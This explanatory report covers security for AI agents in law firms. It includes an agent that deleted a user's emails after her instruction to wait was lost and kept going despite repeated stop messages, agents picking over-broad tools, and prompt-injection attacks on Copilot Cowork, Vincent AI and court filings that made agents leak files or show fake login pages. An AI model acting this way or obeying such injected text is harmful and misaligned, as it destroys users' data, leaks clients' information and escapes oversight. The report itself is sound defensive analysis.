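Some lawyers would rely more on written rules than the agencies do. An article published in Law360 on 5 December 2025, and republished by the law firm Akerman, proposes giving legal agents "free range" to perform tasks, guided by ten embedded rules. It argues that an agent loses much of its usefulness if a firm denies it information or bars it from certain tasks. The proposal is close to the opposite of least privilege. Less than three months later, an agent deleted much of its user's email. The incident did not involve legal work, but it is a good test of the idea.

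### The ten commandments

The rules, called the Legal Agentic AI Commandments, would go into the knowledge base of every agent in the legal industry, a shared store of information that agents consult as they work. Akerman wants the ABA and national bar associations to lead the profession in agreeing on the text.

Rules 1, 5 and 6 bear most directly on security. Rule 1 requires an agent to accept prompts only from the attorney. Rule 5 bars it from accessing nonpublic information unless the attorney expressly directs it to, and rule 6 bars it from sharing such information with anyone but the attorney. Most of the others concern honesty, sources and professional conduct. Rule 10 requires the agent to follow the attorney's instructions and act proactively, as long as this doesn't conflict with the first nine.

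Rule 5 is a written instruction to follow least privilege, which is hard to reconcile with "free range". In the bonus case, an agent that obeyed it would open only the folder of collected emails, as it would if the firm had set a read limit. So the disagreement is mainly about whether the model or other software applies the limit, and less about how much an agent may read.

A bigger problem is that Rule 1, taken literally, stops a paralegal from using the agent and stops one agent from giving work to another. The rule also assumes that the model can tell the attorney's words from an instruction hidden in an opponent's exhibit, which it can't always do.

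Akerman acknowledges this weakness, describing the commandments as "aspirational" and conceding that current technology can't guarantee that a model will follow them. Akerman also calls for independent audits, real-time monitoring and a pause in using any system that breaks a rule, and insists that attorneys keep supervising. These additions are sensible, but a firm that followed the proposal today would give up its access limits in return for rules that may become reliable later.

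### What happened to the inbox

Summer Yue is a director of AI alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that she ran on her Mac mini and instructed from her phone. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, so she tried it on her real one.

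The best evidence of what followed is Yue's own posts, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens the agent's growing text to fit the model's input limit, usually by replacing older parts with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

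The agent then started clearing the inbox. A screenshot in Willison's post shows its plan to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Within three minutes she had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the process.

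The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The Daily Star reports that the agent archived some and moved others to the trash, so Yue could probably recover many of them.

She explained in her posts why the first instruction failed, but not why the stop messages did. The software may have held them until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have processed them and carried on. Either way, a chat message is a poor emergency stop because it relies on the malfunctioning agent to act on it. A better method is to end the program from outside or cancel the token that gives it access to the mailbox.

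IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The promise gives no more protection than the original instruction did, and the model won't receive it in later conversations unless software saves it and includes it.

The ten commandments might not have saved the emails. They might well have survived compaction, because software can add standing rules to the input every time it calls the model. But rule 10 only requires the agent to follow the attorney's instructions, and the instruction to wait was gone. An agent could therefore have emptied the inbox while obeying all ten commandments, as far as it could tell.

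In the bonus case, the same failure in the client's live mailbox could destroy evidence. If the emails could not be recovered, the court would ask under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) whether the client had taken reasonable steps to preserve them. Having the agent work on a copy avoids this danger. The incident also shows that small pilots can miss this failure, because a trial on a closed matter with 200 emails might never trigger compaction. The firm should test the agent on as many documents as it will face in real work.

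### Instructions and enforced rules

Lawson (2026), in *Agentic AI*, draws lessons from the incident for lawyers and writes that Yue "had a confirmation step" but the agent ignored it. In fact, she had only a written instruction asking for one, and no software checked the model's decision to delete before it was carried out.

A written instruction is part of the model's input and makes some replies more likely and others less likely. An enforced rule is built into the software that carries out the model's replies or the system that receives the request. That software or system checks each request against the rule and refuses any that break it, even if the model misinterpreted the rule, no longer has it in its input or never received it.

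The simplest enforced rule for Yue's task was a read-only token. The agent only had to suggest deletions, so it didn't need permission to make them. Yue could have read the list and then granted that permission for a second run. Where a rule is enforced also matters. Yue's agent ran commands on her computer, so it might have found a way around a block in one email tool. A read-only token would still have worked, because the mail provider checks the token whichever program sends the request.

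Enforced rules fail too, usually because someone sets them wrongly, and a written statement doesn't correct the setting. In laboratory tests in 2026, companies told agents with internet access that they had none.

### How an approval gate works

A read-only token doesn't work when the agent's job includes sending something. Suppose the agent in the bonus case has to email a records vendor. The model writes a request to send the message, and the software recognises the type of action, stores the request and pauses. It shows a named person the recipient, the text and the attachments. If she approves, the software sends exactly what it stored. If she refuses, it sends nothing and reports the refusal to the model. The same mechanism could enforce California's ban on autonomous court filing.

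Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a widely available example of an agent that works across a user's email, calendar, Teams messages and files with the user's own permissions. Microsoft's *Application card* describes action approval as Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and lists it separately from the written instructions that guide the model. Before Cowork sends an email, a dialog shows the full message above a Send button, according to *Explore how Cowork works*.

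According to Microsoft's user instructions, the dialog also has a "Don't ask again" option, which skips the question for similar actions during the rest of the conversation, and an "Approve All" option, which approves everything that is waiting. Some actions come with only a summary, and some background steps, such as running a script, don't appear individually. A lawyer who clicks "Don't ask again" on a harmless email to a vendor may also have approved the next email, whoever receives it.

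A gate protects the client only if the person approving an action can see the action itself and not just the model's description of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) makes the same point, that a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop". The software must also carry out the action the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action carried out differs from the one approved.

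### Messages that skipped the gate

An approval gate has no effect on actions that its designers left out. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, describes such a gap in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison summarised on 26 May 2026. It found that Cowork asked for approval before sending messages to other people but not before sending them to its own user. Users had no setting to change this.

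The exemption for messages to oneself is risky, even though such messages seem to go nowhere. PromptArmor showed that a hidden instruction could make Cowork send its user a message that leaked links to the user's files when the user opened it. Anyone with such a link could download the file. The instruction was hidden in a skill, a file of reusable instructions of the kind that people find online and upload. The user had only asked for a summary of the week's work, and the task log never showed the harmful message's content.

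PromptArmor's attack worked in all five of its own trials. These trials show that the attack was possible and fairly dependable, but they don't measure how often criminals use it. PromptArmor attributes the risk to the product's design rather than a specific bug. It also warns about scheduled tasks, because nobody is watching when they start. A partner who scheduled a summary of the bonus case for every Friday could leak new documents each week without making another decision.

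PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a different flaw, which let attackers escape Cowork's sandbox. PromptArmor reported it on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it by 19 August. During the attack, the stop button didn't end background processes.

Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), a help page updated in August, promises approval for "actions involving other people", which doesn't cover messages to oneself. The page mentions no change to the exemption for those messages, so a law firm should assume that it remains until its own test shows otherwise. For scheduled tasks, Cowork may ask for approval during setup so that later runs need nobody present. The person who approves such a task can't have seen the messages it will send.

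On 1 December 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot's connectors to outside services, which could previously only read content, can now create, change and delete it. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports that Copilot asks for approval before each change by default, but users may choose "Always allow" for a tool. Administrators can switch the connectors off. A firm that connected a service when Copilot could only read from it should reconsider whether to keep the connection.

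### Approving without reading

Even requiring human approval for every action fails if people approve requests without reading them. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI developer Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and says that people who see too many requests stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands.

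A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 is stronger evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports that testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a separate AI model that checks each command, blocked 89 percent. Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. But the test would have to be very biased for the testers' real performance to count as good protection.

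An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), had less extreme but still worrying results. Participants approved between 40 and 67 percent of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, depending on the version of the system. In an initial sample of 94 people, the version that had participants write their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Enforcement therefore protects a firm only if the rules are good, and a firm shouldn't leave each lawyer to write their own.

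Unclear approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. A request to run a script may show only the script's name, so the user approves whatever code it contains.

Nearly all this evidence comes from software rather than law. A programmer may see dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon. Lawyers who approve three outgoing emails a day may well do better, because they have more time for each and could lose their licence. They would probably do worse if the firm required approval for each of the 3,100 labels in the bonus case.

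The remedy is to ask for approval less often and give more information each time. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans that its agent proposes, according to Hyrax, so people evidently exercise judgment when the question seems worth their time. In the bonus case, the firm could ask a lawyer to approve the review plan at the start and, at the end, the documents that will go to the other side. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should also show whether an action can be undone. A lawyer could then focus on the production, which she can't fully take back, rather than on labels she can change later.

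Firms also have to stop people from switching off the gate. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends prohibiting "Don't ask again" for actions that send or change something, and treating Cowork as suitable only for pilots in legal departments until the controls are in place. It names no setting that would enforce the prohibition, and without one the firm is relying on a written instruction to its lawyers.

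Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, has such a setting. Organisations can decide whether members may choose "Always allow" for connected tools that can change data, and by default members may not. Anthropic is also making automatic approval the starting mode for new tasks on its Team plans, while most tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval. A small law firm on a Team plan should check which mode its tasks start in. A classifier may well catch more dangerous actions than a tired lawyer, but California's guidance requires human review before an agent sends client information outside the firm. The firm can use both by having the classifier check actions before a person reviews them.

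### What enforced limits can't judge

Gates and permissions work well for controlling which actions an agent takes, but they don't ensure that a permitted action is wise. The agent in the bonus case may be allowed to draft a letter to the other side, and no permission prevents the draft from hinting at how much the client would pay to settle. The partner at the gate may notice the hint, but the agent is less likely to include it if someone has told it what not to reveal.

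Actions that are each permitted can also cause trouble in combination. Suppose the agent copies a paragraph of the company lawyer's advice into an internal chronology, and a week later prepares the same chronology for an expert witness. It is allowed to do both. At the gate, the partner sees an ordinary chronology, with nothing to show where the paragraph came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. An instruction to keep legal advice out of chronologies would help at the first step, and so would software that labels the paragraph as privileged and keeps the label attached when the paragraph is copied.

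The commandments are useful here because no permission can make an agent honest, as rule 3 requires, or stop it from inventing a source, which rule 7 forbids. Both depend on the model's training and instructions, with a lawyer checking the result. Good instructions also help the gate, because if the model proposes fewer bad actions, the software can interrupt people less often, and they may read more carefully when it does.

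Akerman is also right that limits have drawbacks. An agent that can't reach the relevant documents gives generic answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that a sandbox takes work to maintain because every new capability needs configuring. But how much a limit hinders an agent depends on the task, and the bonus agent works just as well without access to other clients' files. A firm can therefore keep the rules on honesty as instructions and turn rule 5 into a permission, so that "expressly directed" means a lawyer has given the agent access to a particular matter.

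## The Filevine token: permissions by firm, by matter and by task

A firm that enforces access limits in software still has to decide how wide each limit should be. In December 2025, Alex Schapiro disclosed a flaw involving the widest possible limit, a single token for all of a law firm's files. No AI agent was involved, but the case matters for agents because a token gives the same access to any person, ordinary program or agent that holds it.

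### An administrator token for anyone who asked

Filevine sells software to law firms, including AI tools. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (Schapiro, 2025) describes a test of how the company handled data security. Schapiro searched Filevine's web addresses for a public demonstration site and found a page that never finished loading. The page's code pointed to a service that recommended folders for a project, so Schapiro sent it a request with a made-up project name. The service required no password or other proof of identity, and it returned a list of folders and a token for a law firm's online file store, Box.

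The token had full administrator rights over the firm's entire Box store. To confirm this, Schapiro searched for the word "confidential", got nearly 100,000 results and stopped testing. That number is only a rough guide to the exposure. Lawyers put the word in email footers and contract templates, so some results were probably harmless, and plenty of sensitive documents don't contain it. Schapiro believes the store held millions of sensitive documents but did not verify this.

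Schapiro discovered and reported the flaw on 27 October 2025. Filevine promised a quick fix on 4 November, confirmed on 21 November that the flaw was fixed, and allowed Schapiro to publish the post on 3 December. Schapiro called the company responsive and professional. An update to the post adds that such flaws are routine at big companies, and that nobody should use this one to attack Filevine, because that would encourage companies to hide their mistakes.

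After talking to Filevine, Schapiro also wrote that the incident affected only one client, a law firm, and involved a "non-production instance", a copy of the software outside the main live service. Even so, the documents at risk were real, because according to Schapiro the token opened the firm's current file store. The post includes no statement from the affected firm. The web address contained the name Margolis, but when someone from a firm called Margolis PLLC asked, Schapiro confirmed that it was not the firm affected.

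A login check would have kept strangers out, but a narrower token would have protected most of the files even without one. A service that recommends folders presumably needs to read folder names, but it doesn't need to open the files inside them. A visitor's browser doesn't need a token at all. An approval gate in Filevine's software would not have helped, because anyone with the token could access Box directly.

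In contract terms updated on 30 July 2026, Filevine promises that access to systems with client data requires unique credentials issued under the principle of least privilege. A firm should ask whether that promise covers the tokens Filevine's software uses to reach the firm's accounts with other companies.

### What a task needs and what the agent holds

An agent has least privilege when the set of permissions it holds, P, is exactly the set its task needs, N. Each permission pairs an action with an object, such as "read file 17" or "send email to the records vendor". The excess, P minus N, is every permission the agent holds but doesn't need. If P lacks something in N, the agent can't finish the task properly.

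Someone who takes control of the agent can use all of P, and least privilege can cut this down only as far as N.

Suppose a firm has 4,000 matters with 2,500 documents each. A lawyer who works on 30 of those matters asks an agent to summarise 200 witness statements, all in one folder. The firm could give the agent any of four tokens.

| Token covers | Documents within reach | Excess over the 200 needed |
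|---|---|---|
| The whole firm | 10,000,000 | 9,999,800 |
| The lawyer's 30 matters | 75,000 | 74,800 |
| One matter | 2,500 | 2,300 |
| One folder, for this task | 200 | 0 |

The summary would be the same with any of these tokens. Replacing the firm's token with the lawyer's removes more than 99 percent of the excess, but most of what remains belongs to other clients. Narrowing access to the matter removes only 72,500 more documents, but it may be the most important step for legal ethics, because a leak would then harm only one client and the agent couldn't carry information from one matter into another. The folder token also protects the client's own legal advice, which is probably filed elsewhere in the same matter.

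Document counts don't measure harm. A single memo in which the client's lawyer admits that the case is weak could do more damage than 2,000 invoices. But a firm can exclude the documents a task doesn't need without working out which ones are dangerous.

A token for one folder can still grant too much access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes several levels at which limits can apply. A firm can restrict which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at a given step, which file or recipient it may name, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what it may pass on to a sub-agent. In the example, the agent might need the text of the statements but not the witnesses' home addresses.

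### Reading, writing, sending and deleting

The table counts only documents the agent can read, but an administrator token usually allows much more. With permission to write, an agent could alter a witness statement, or add a document with instructions that a later agent will read. With permission to delete, it could destroy evidence. With permission to send, it could leak the files it can read, and sharing a link has the same effect as sending the file. The summarising agent needs to read 200 files and write one new document. It doesn't need to change the originals, or to delete or send anything.

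Some products let a firm remove individual actions. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy head of security at Anthropic, explains how the company does this for its office agent. Administrators can let the agent draft messages but not send them, or search files but not delete them. Clinton points out that an agent with a web browser or a command line has more ways to act. It could delete a file through the file store's website even if the firm had removed the delete tool. As with Summer Yue's inbox, a limit in the token is safer because the file store applies it to every request.

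Box lets a program exchange a broad token for a narrower one, restricted to listed actions and, optionally, to a particular file or folder. A token restricted to one folder would have exposed only that folder instead of the whole store. But the details are easy to get wrong. Box's *Customize Access* describes a token for previewing and downloading the contents of one folder, but the sample request beside the description specifies upload permission. A programmer who copied the sample for a review agent would let the agent add files to the folder.

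### How long a token lasts

Box tokens expire after 60 minutes, and their owner can revoke them sooner. Expiry helps most when someone finds an old token in a log or a saved script. It helps less against an attack in progress, because a program copying ten files a second could take 36,000 documents before the token expired, and the 200 witness statements in 20 seconds. In the Filevine case, a short lifetime would probably have helped little, since the service appears to have given a token to anyone who asked and could have given them another an hour later.

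Many legal tasks run longer than an hour, so some program has to obtain new tokens. If the agent can do this itself, the short lifetime offers little protection against someone who controls the agent. Clinton recommends that the environment in which an agent runs "should never hold a credential worth stealing". In Anthropic's remote sessions, a separate program adds the token to each request after it leaves that environment. The agent can still misuse the connection while it is running, but an attacker can't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

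Renewal is also a good time to check whether the agent still needs access. The firm could make the program refuse new tokens once the matter closes or the lawyer leaves the team.

### Acting as the lawyer or as itself

An agent can act under a lawyer's identity or under its own. Clinton describes most of Anthropic's agents as doing one or the other. Some have their own single-purpose accounts with no person attached. Others use the credentials of an employee who sits at the keyboard and answers for the results. Clinton finds accountability least clear in between, when an agent uses a person's access in systems that the person isn't watching. A document review that runs overnight under a partner's name is an example.

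The advantage of running the agent under the lawyer's identity is that the firm's ethical walls, if they work, automatically apply to the agent too. But the agent also gets access to all 30 of the lawyer's matters, and the log may not show whether the lawyer or the agent opened a file. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems if the firm limits what that account can access. If the firm instead creates one account with access to every matter and lets everybody use the agent, the agent becomes a "confused deputy", meaning that people can use its access to reach matters they aren't allowed to see.

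A firm that already checks both the lawyer's and the agent's permissions can add the task as a third condition. Here the lawyer may open 75,000 documents, the agent's account covers the 2,500 in this matter, and the task covers 200 of those. The agent can open only the 200 documents that are in all three sets.

### Badly set folders

Law firms' records of who may open what are often wrong. Someone may have shared a folder of partners' pay with "everyone" in 2019 because a link didn't work. An associate who joined last year could open the folder but doesn't know it exists. An agent that searches everything the associate can open will find it in seconds. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, make the general point that an agent with a person's credential gets that person's access but not the habits that normally limit how the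 person uses it.

A guest essay for Security Boulevard, *The hidden risks lurking beneath legal AI* (2026), describes a firm that let an AI research tool index its old closed matters. The essay doesn't name the firm, so readers can't check the story, but it is plausible because access lists go out of date once nobody is working on a matter.

A firm should therefore check for folders with the wrong permissions before it connects an agent. A simple test is to use the agent to search for words such as "salary", "settlement" and "disciplinary" from a junior employee's account. Limiting the token to a single matter also reduces the problem, because the agent can't reach wrongly shared folders elsewhere in the firm.

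### How a search index can cross an ethical wall

An AI search tool usually reads documents in advance, under an account with wide access, and stores their text in an index so that it can answer questions quickly. The document system's access checks don't automatically apply to this copy. Unless the index also stores who may see each document, a search can return text from behind an ethical wall.

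The index can also be out of date. Suppose the conflicts team puts up a wall at 10 a.m., and the index copies the access lists at midnight. For 14 hours, the document system would block the file, but the search tool would still quote from it. *Know what your firm knows*, by DeepJudge, which sells legal search software, recommends copying access controls from the original systems or from the firm's ethical-wall software. A safer design would also check the live access list before returning any passage, though this would slow each search.

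Intapp warns that many ethical walls are a set of disconnected controls, with one for files, another for email and a third for the practice management system. Lawyers who look in one place at a time may never notice the gaps between these controls. An agent that searches every system at once is much more likely to find a gap. Intapp sells ethical-wall software and so profits from this concern, but the technical point is sound.

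Filtering the agent's answer comes too late. *Agents and Ethical Walls*, by the legal AI company Harvey, points out that existing walls control a person's access to a resource, and warns that agents change this. If the software hides a walled document only from the lawyer, the agent has still read it and may use its contents in other work. A firm defending itself would much rather show that its agent never received the file than that the agent read it but didn't disclose it.

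### Progent: rules that follow the task

Nobody at a law firm has time to write new permissions for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to automate writing them. The software, also called Progent, checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, so a rule can allow messages to one person and nobody else.

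A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading emails and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to comply, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

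The injection might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed set of rules with the current one. The change takes effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every call that the new rules would allow. Otherwise, it needs approval, either from a person or through a setting that the user chose in advance.

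Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted injections. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests Progent automatically approved every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes widened the rules, so a reviewer would have far fewer requests to read than if every action needed approval.

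One rival defence removed whole tools before the task began, without considering the arguments of individual tool calls. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work. A law firm can expect the same problems if its only choice is between an agent that can email anyone and one that can't email at all. A rule that allows email only to the records vendor avoids both.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that reviews Progent and other defences, argues that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand and that hostile text could lead the system to loosen its own limits. The solver detects the loosening, but this helps only if whoever reviews the change rejects it. Progent also does not stop attacks that alter the agent's written answer without triggering a forbidden tool call.

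Attack rates depend heavily on the test and the model. Shi and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, which is now old. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports much higher average success rates: 90.55 percent against agents that chose one step at a time and 79.05 percent against agents that planned first. A law firm can't estimate its own risk from these figures, but the large drop when Progent is added to the same test is better evidence that limits work.

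### What limits cost: the 2026 boundary experiment

Millstone and colleagues measured more carefully how much useful work an agent can still do under restrictions. They work at Redpanda Data, a software company, and tested a simplified version of its product, which places a boundary between the agent and the data. The boundary checks each request before it goes out and removes forbidden records, fields and phrases from the reply before the model receives it.

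Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which businesses use to track work and support requests. The researchers ran 3,621 trials across all versions of the experiment. They counted a security failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if the agent made a forbidden change. An AI judge decided whether the agent had completed the task.

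| Outcome, percent of trials | No rules | Six written rules | Written rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 63.3 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Task done | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |
| Allowed work done safely | 19.1 | 22.0 | 58.9 |

The written rules cut the share of answers containing exact protected values from 27.5 percent to 3.7 percent, but the agents still read the protected data about as often. If the data were a file behind an ethical wall, reading it would itself be a breach, so the rules would have hidden most of the breaches without preventing them.

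Task completion fell by 18 points when the researchers added the boundary. Much of that fall, though not necessarily all of it, probably comes from work that the agents should not have done. The boundary was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, and the judge counted all 12 as incomplete. The agents finished about 73 percent of the other 59.

The tasks were also far from typical. The boundary should have let only five of the 71 through untouched, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such limits obstruct ordinary work. The headline drop in failures is also partly due to some scenarios having many more tasks than others. When the researchers gave every scenario equal weight, the reduction was still very large, at 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

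Limiting an agent's access by matter or folder may not be enough. In another part of the experiment, which used one model, 46.7 percent of trials had no security failure when the only limits were on which records the agent could retrieve. The figure rose to 100 percent when the researchers also removed or masked sensitive content within permitted records and guarded against forbidden changes. Legal files have the same problem, since an email chain that the agent has to read for its dates may also include two paragraphs of legal advice.

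The boundary didn't stop every disclosure. In four trials, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden field for different names and reported how many records matched. A law firm's search tool could leak information in the same way if a lawyer behind an ethical wall searched for documents about a takeover and saw that three existed but were restricted.

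### Tasks that fail and permissions that creep back

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares limiting permissions by role with limiting them by task. The study uses an invented company with six departments, one of them legal, and 15 kinds of permission. Limits by department reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9 percent compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. Adding limits by task, which a small AI model set from the task's description, increased the reduction to 84.4 percent. But 21 to 23 percent of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should cause this in fewer than 10 percent of tasks, and no version met that threshold.

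These figures come from comparing lists of permissions, without live attacks. The exposure measure also rises when permissions that a task needed are removed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100 percent. Even so, the comparison supports limits by task over limits by role and gives some idea of the trade-offs.

In legal work, the worst outcome is probably a task that fails but seems to succeed. An agent without access to the folder of exhibits could produce a neat chronology that leaves out a key meeting, and the lawyer might not notice. Along with the result, the software should list anything in the matter that the agent was refused access to. It should not mention documents behind an ethical wall, because that would reveal that they exist.

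*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) finds that agents often choose a tool with wide permissions when a narrower one would do, and do so even more after a tool temporarily fails. Prompt instructions helped only slightly. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained agents to use less excess authority and reduced its use by 6.99 percentage points, but they regard training as a supplement to permission gates and sandboxes. If a firm gives an agent a search tool for one matter and leaves a firm-wide search tool available as a backup, it should expect the agent to use the backup when the narrow tool is slow.

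People widen permissions too. For example, a lawyer with a filing due at midnight finds that the agent can't open a folder, so the help desk gives it access to the whole matter, or to every matter in the department. Nobody removes the access after the filing. Suppose a fifth of tasks run into a missing permission, roughly as in Noyan's study, and each time the firm permanently adds one more matter. After about 150 tasks, an agent that started with access to one matter would have access to 31, more than the lawyer in the earlier example has.

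A firm should make every extra permission expire with the task, and should separate the power to narrow access from the power to widen it. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, whoever is responsible for the data decides the maximum access, and the people who build an agent can only reduce it. At a law firm, the conflicts team could set the maximum for each matter, and the lawyer could choose folders within it. That would prevent a tired lawyer from approving access to another client's file.

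The firm should count how often the limits block legitimate work, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends. If lawyers have to approve the same folder every week, the limit is probably too tight, and they will look for ways around it. It makes sense to remove permissions that no task has used for a few months, even if they have caused no trouble, because a new model may start using them. Clinton reports that when Anthropic gave its incident-response agent a newer model in November 2025, with the same tools and permissions, the agent began asking another agent to write fixes, which it had never done. A person reviewed the fix, and no harm resulted.

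## Vincent AI and hidden text in legal documents

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can gain through an AI tool, but they don't keep hostile text away from it. Lawyers have to read documents from strangers, and any of these may contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction. In December 2025, PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use such a document against a research assistant built for lawyers.

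### The false login page

Vincent AI helps lawyers with legal research and analysis. Its developer, vLex, counts eight of the top ten global law firms among its customers. The legal software company Clio had just bought vLex for $1 billion.

PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a test with a document that a lawyer might find online, such as a study of case law. The testers hid a made-up witness quotation containing web page code at the bottom of the document, in white text on a white background. A user uploaded the document and asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, and Vincent copied the hidden one along with the others. The user's browser then ran the code as part of vLex's page, and the code covered the chat with a page from the attacker's server that imitated the vLex login screen. Whatever the user typed into it appeared in the attacker's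 log.

The model arguably did what the user wanted, since the user asked for every quotation and the hidden text looked like one. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents might not have helped, because this attack didn't depend on an obvious instruction. The more basic fault was in the software that displayed the answer, which should have shown the code as plain text.

PromptArmor also got scripts to run in the user's browser, and one displayed the session cookies that keep a user logged in. Because vLex stores chats, a script could run again whenever someone reopened the chat. PromptArmor inferred that attackers could have stolen those cookies, forced downloads or extracted data without a click, but it did not describe demonstrating those attacks. It did not report that attackers could run code on vLex's servers or take data from other customers, though that doesn't prove they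 couldn't. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them.

The usual limits on agents would have done little to stop this attack. It didn't require Vincent to have permission to send or delete anything, and a sandbox around the model would not have restricted code that ran in the lawyer's browser. Narrower permissions on the lawyer's own account would have reduced the damage from a stolen password.

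PromptArmor recommends that firms restrict who can see collections of untrusted documents and prohibit uploads from unverified internet sources. A firm can follow the second recommendation for articles about case law, but not for documents the other side produces in discovery.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion with hidden instructions in four-point white type. He wanted any AI model that read the motion to agree with it and help reverse an earlier ruling against him. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed the text on a printout.

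The judge warned Elliott not to conceal text, but Elliott did it again. According to Alston Privacy, the later passages were nonsense rather than further instructions to AI. EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes a hidden greeting that he filed on the morning of his hearing, along with a hidden link to a YouTube video. Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. On 6 August the judge took away his right to file electronically, so he must now file on paper and in person.

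Connecticut's courts don't run AI over filings, so the instructions had no effect on the case. Spader imposed the sanction anyway, because "the wrong lies in the attempt", and compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge that the other side can't answer. Elliott had addressed the instructions to any AI model, not only the court's, so they could also have affected a model the defendant's lawyers used to read the motion. Spader warned that with such techniques "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output".

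In Brazil, an AI system did read the document. Two lawyers opened a case before a labour court in Parauapebas with a petition that contained a hidden instruction for an AI to contest the petition superficially and not challenge the attached documents, whatever other commands it received. The court used Galileu, a tool developed by a regional labour court and now available nationally. According to the regional court's statement, reproduced in translation in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passages, alerted the user and kept the malicious content from being processed. The judge examined the passages himself before deciding what to do.

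The court ruled on 12 May 2026. It fined the lawyers 10 percent of the amount in dispute, about R$84,000 or US$16,000, and referred them to the bar, according to Lee and Wood. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. Four weeks later, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) from the CNJ, the national council that oversees Brazil's courts, proposed measures to prevent and detect hidden commands.

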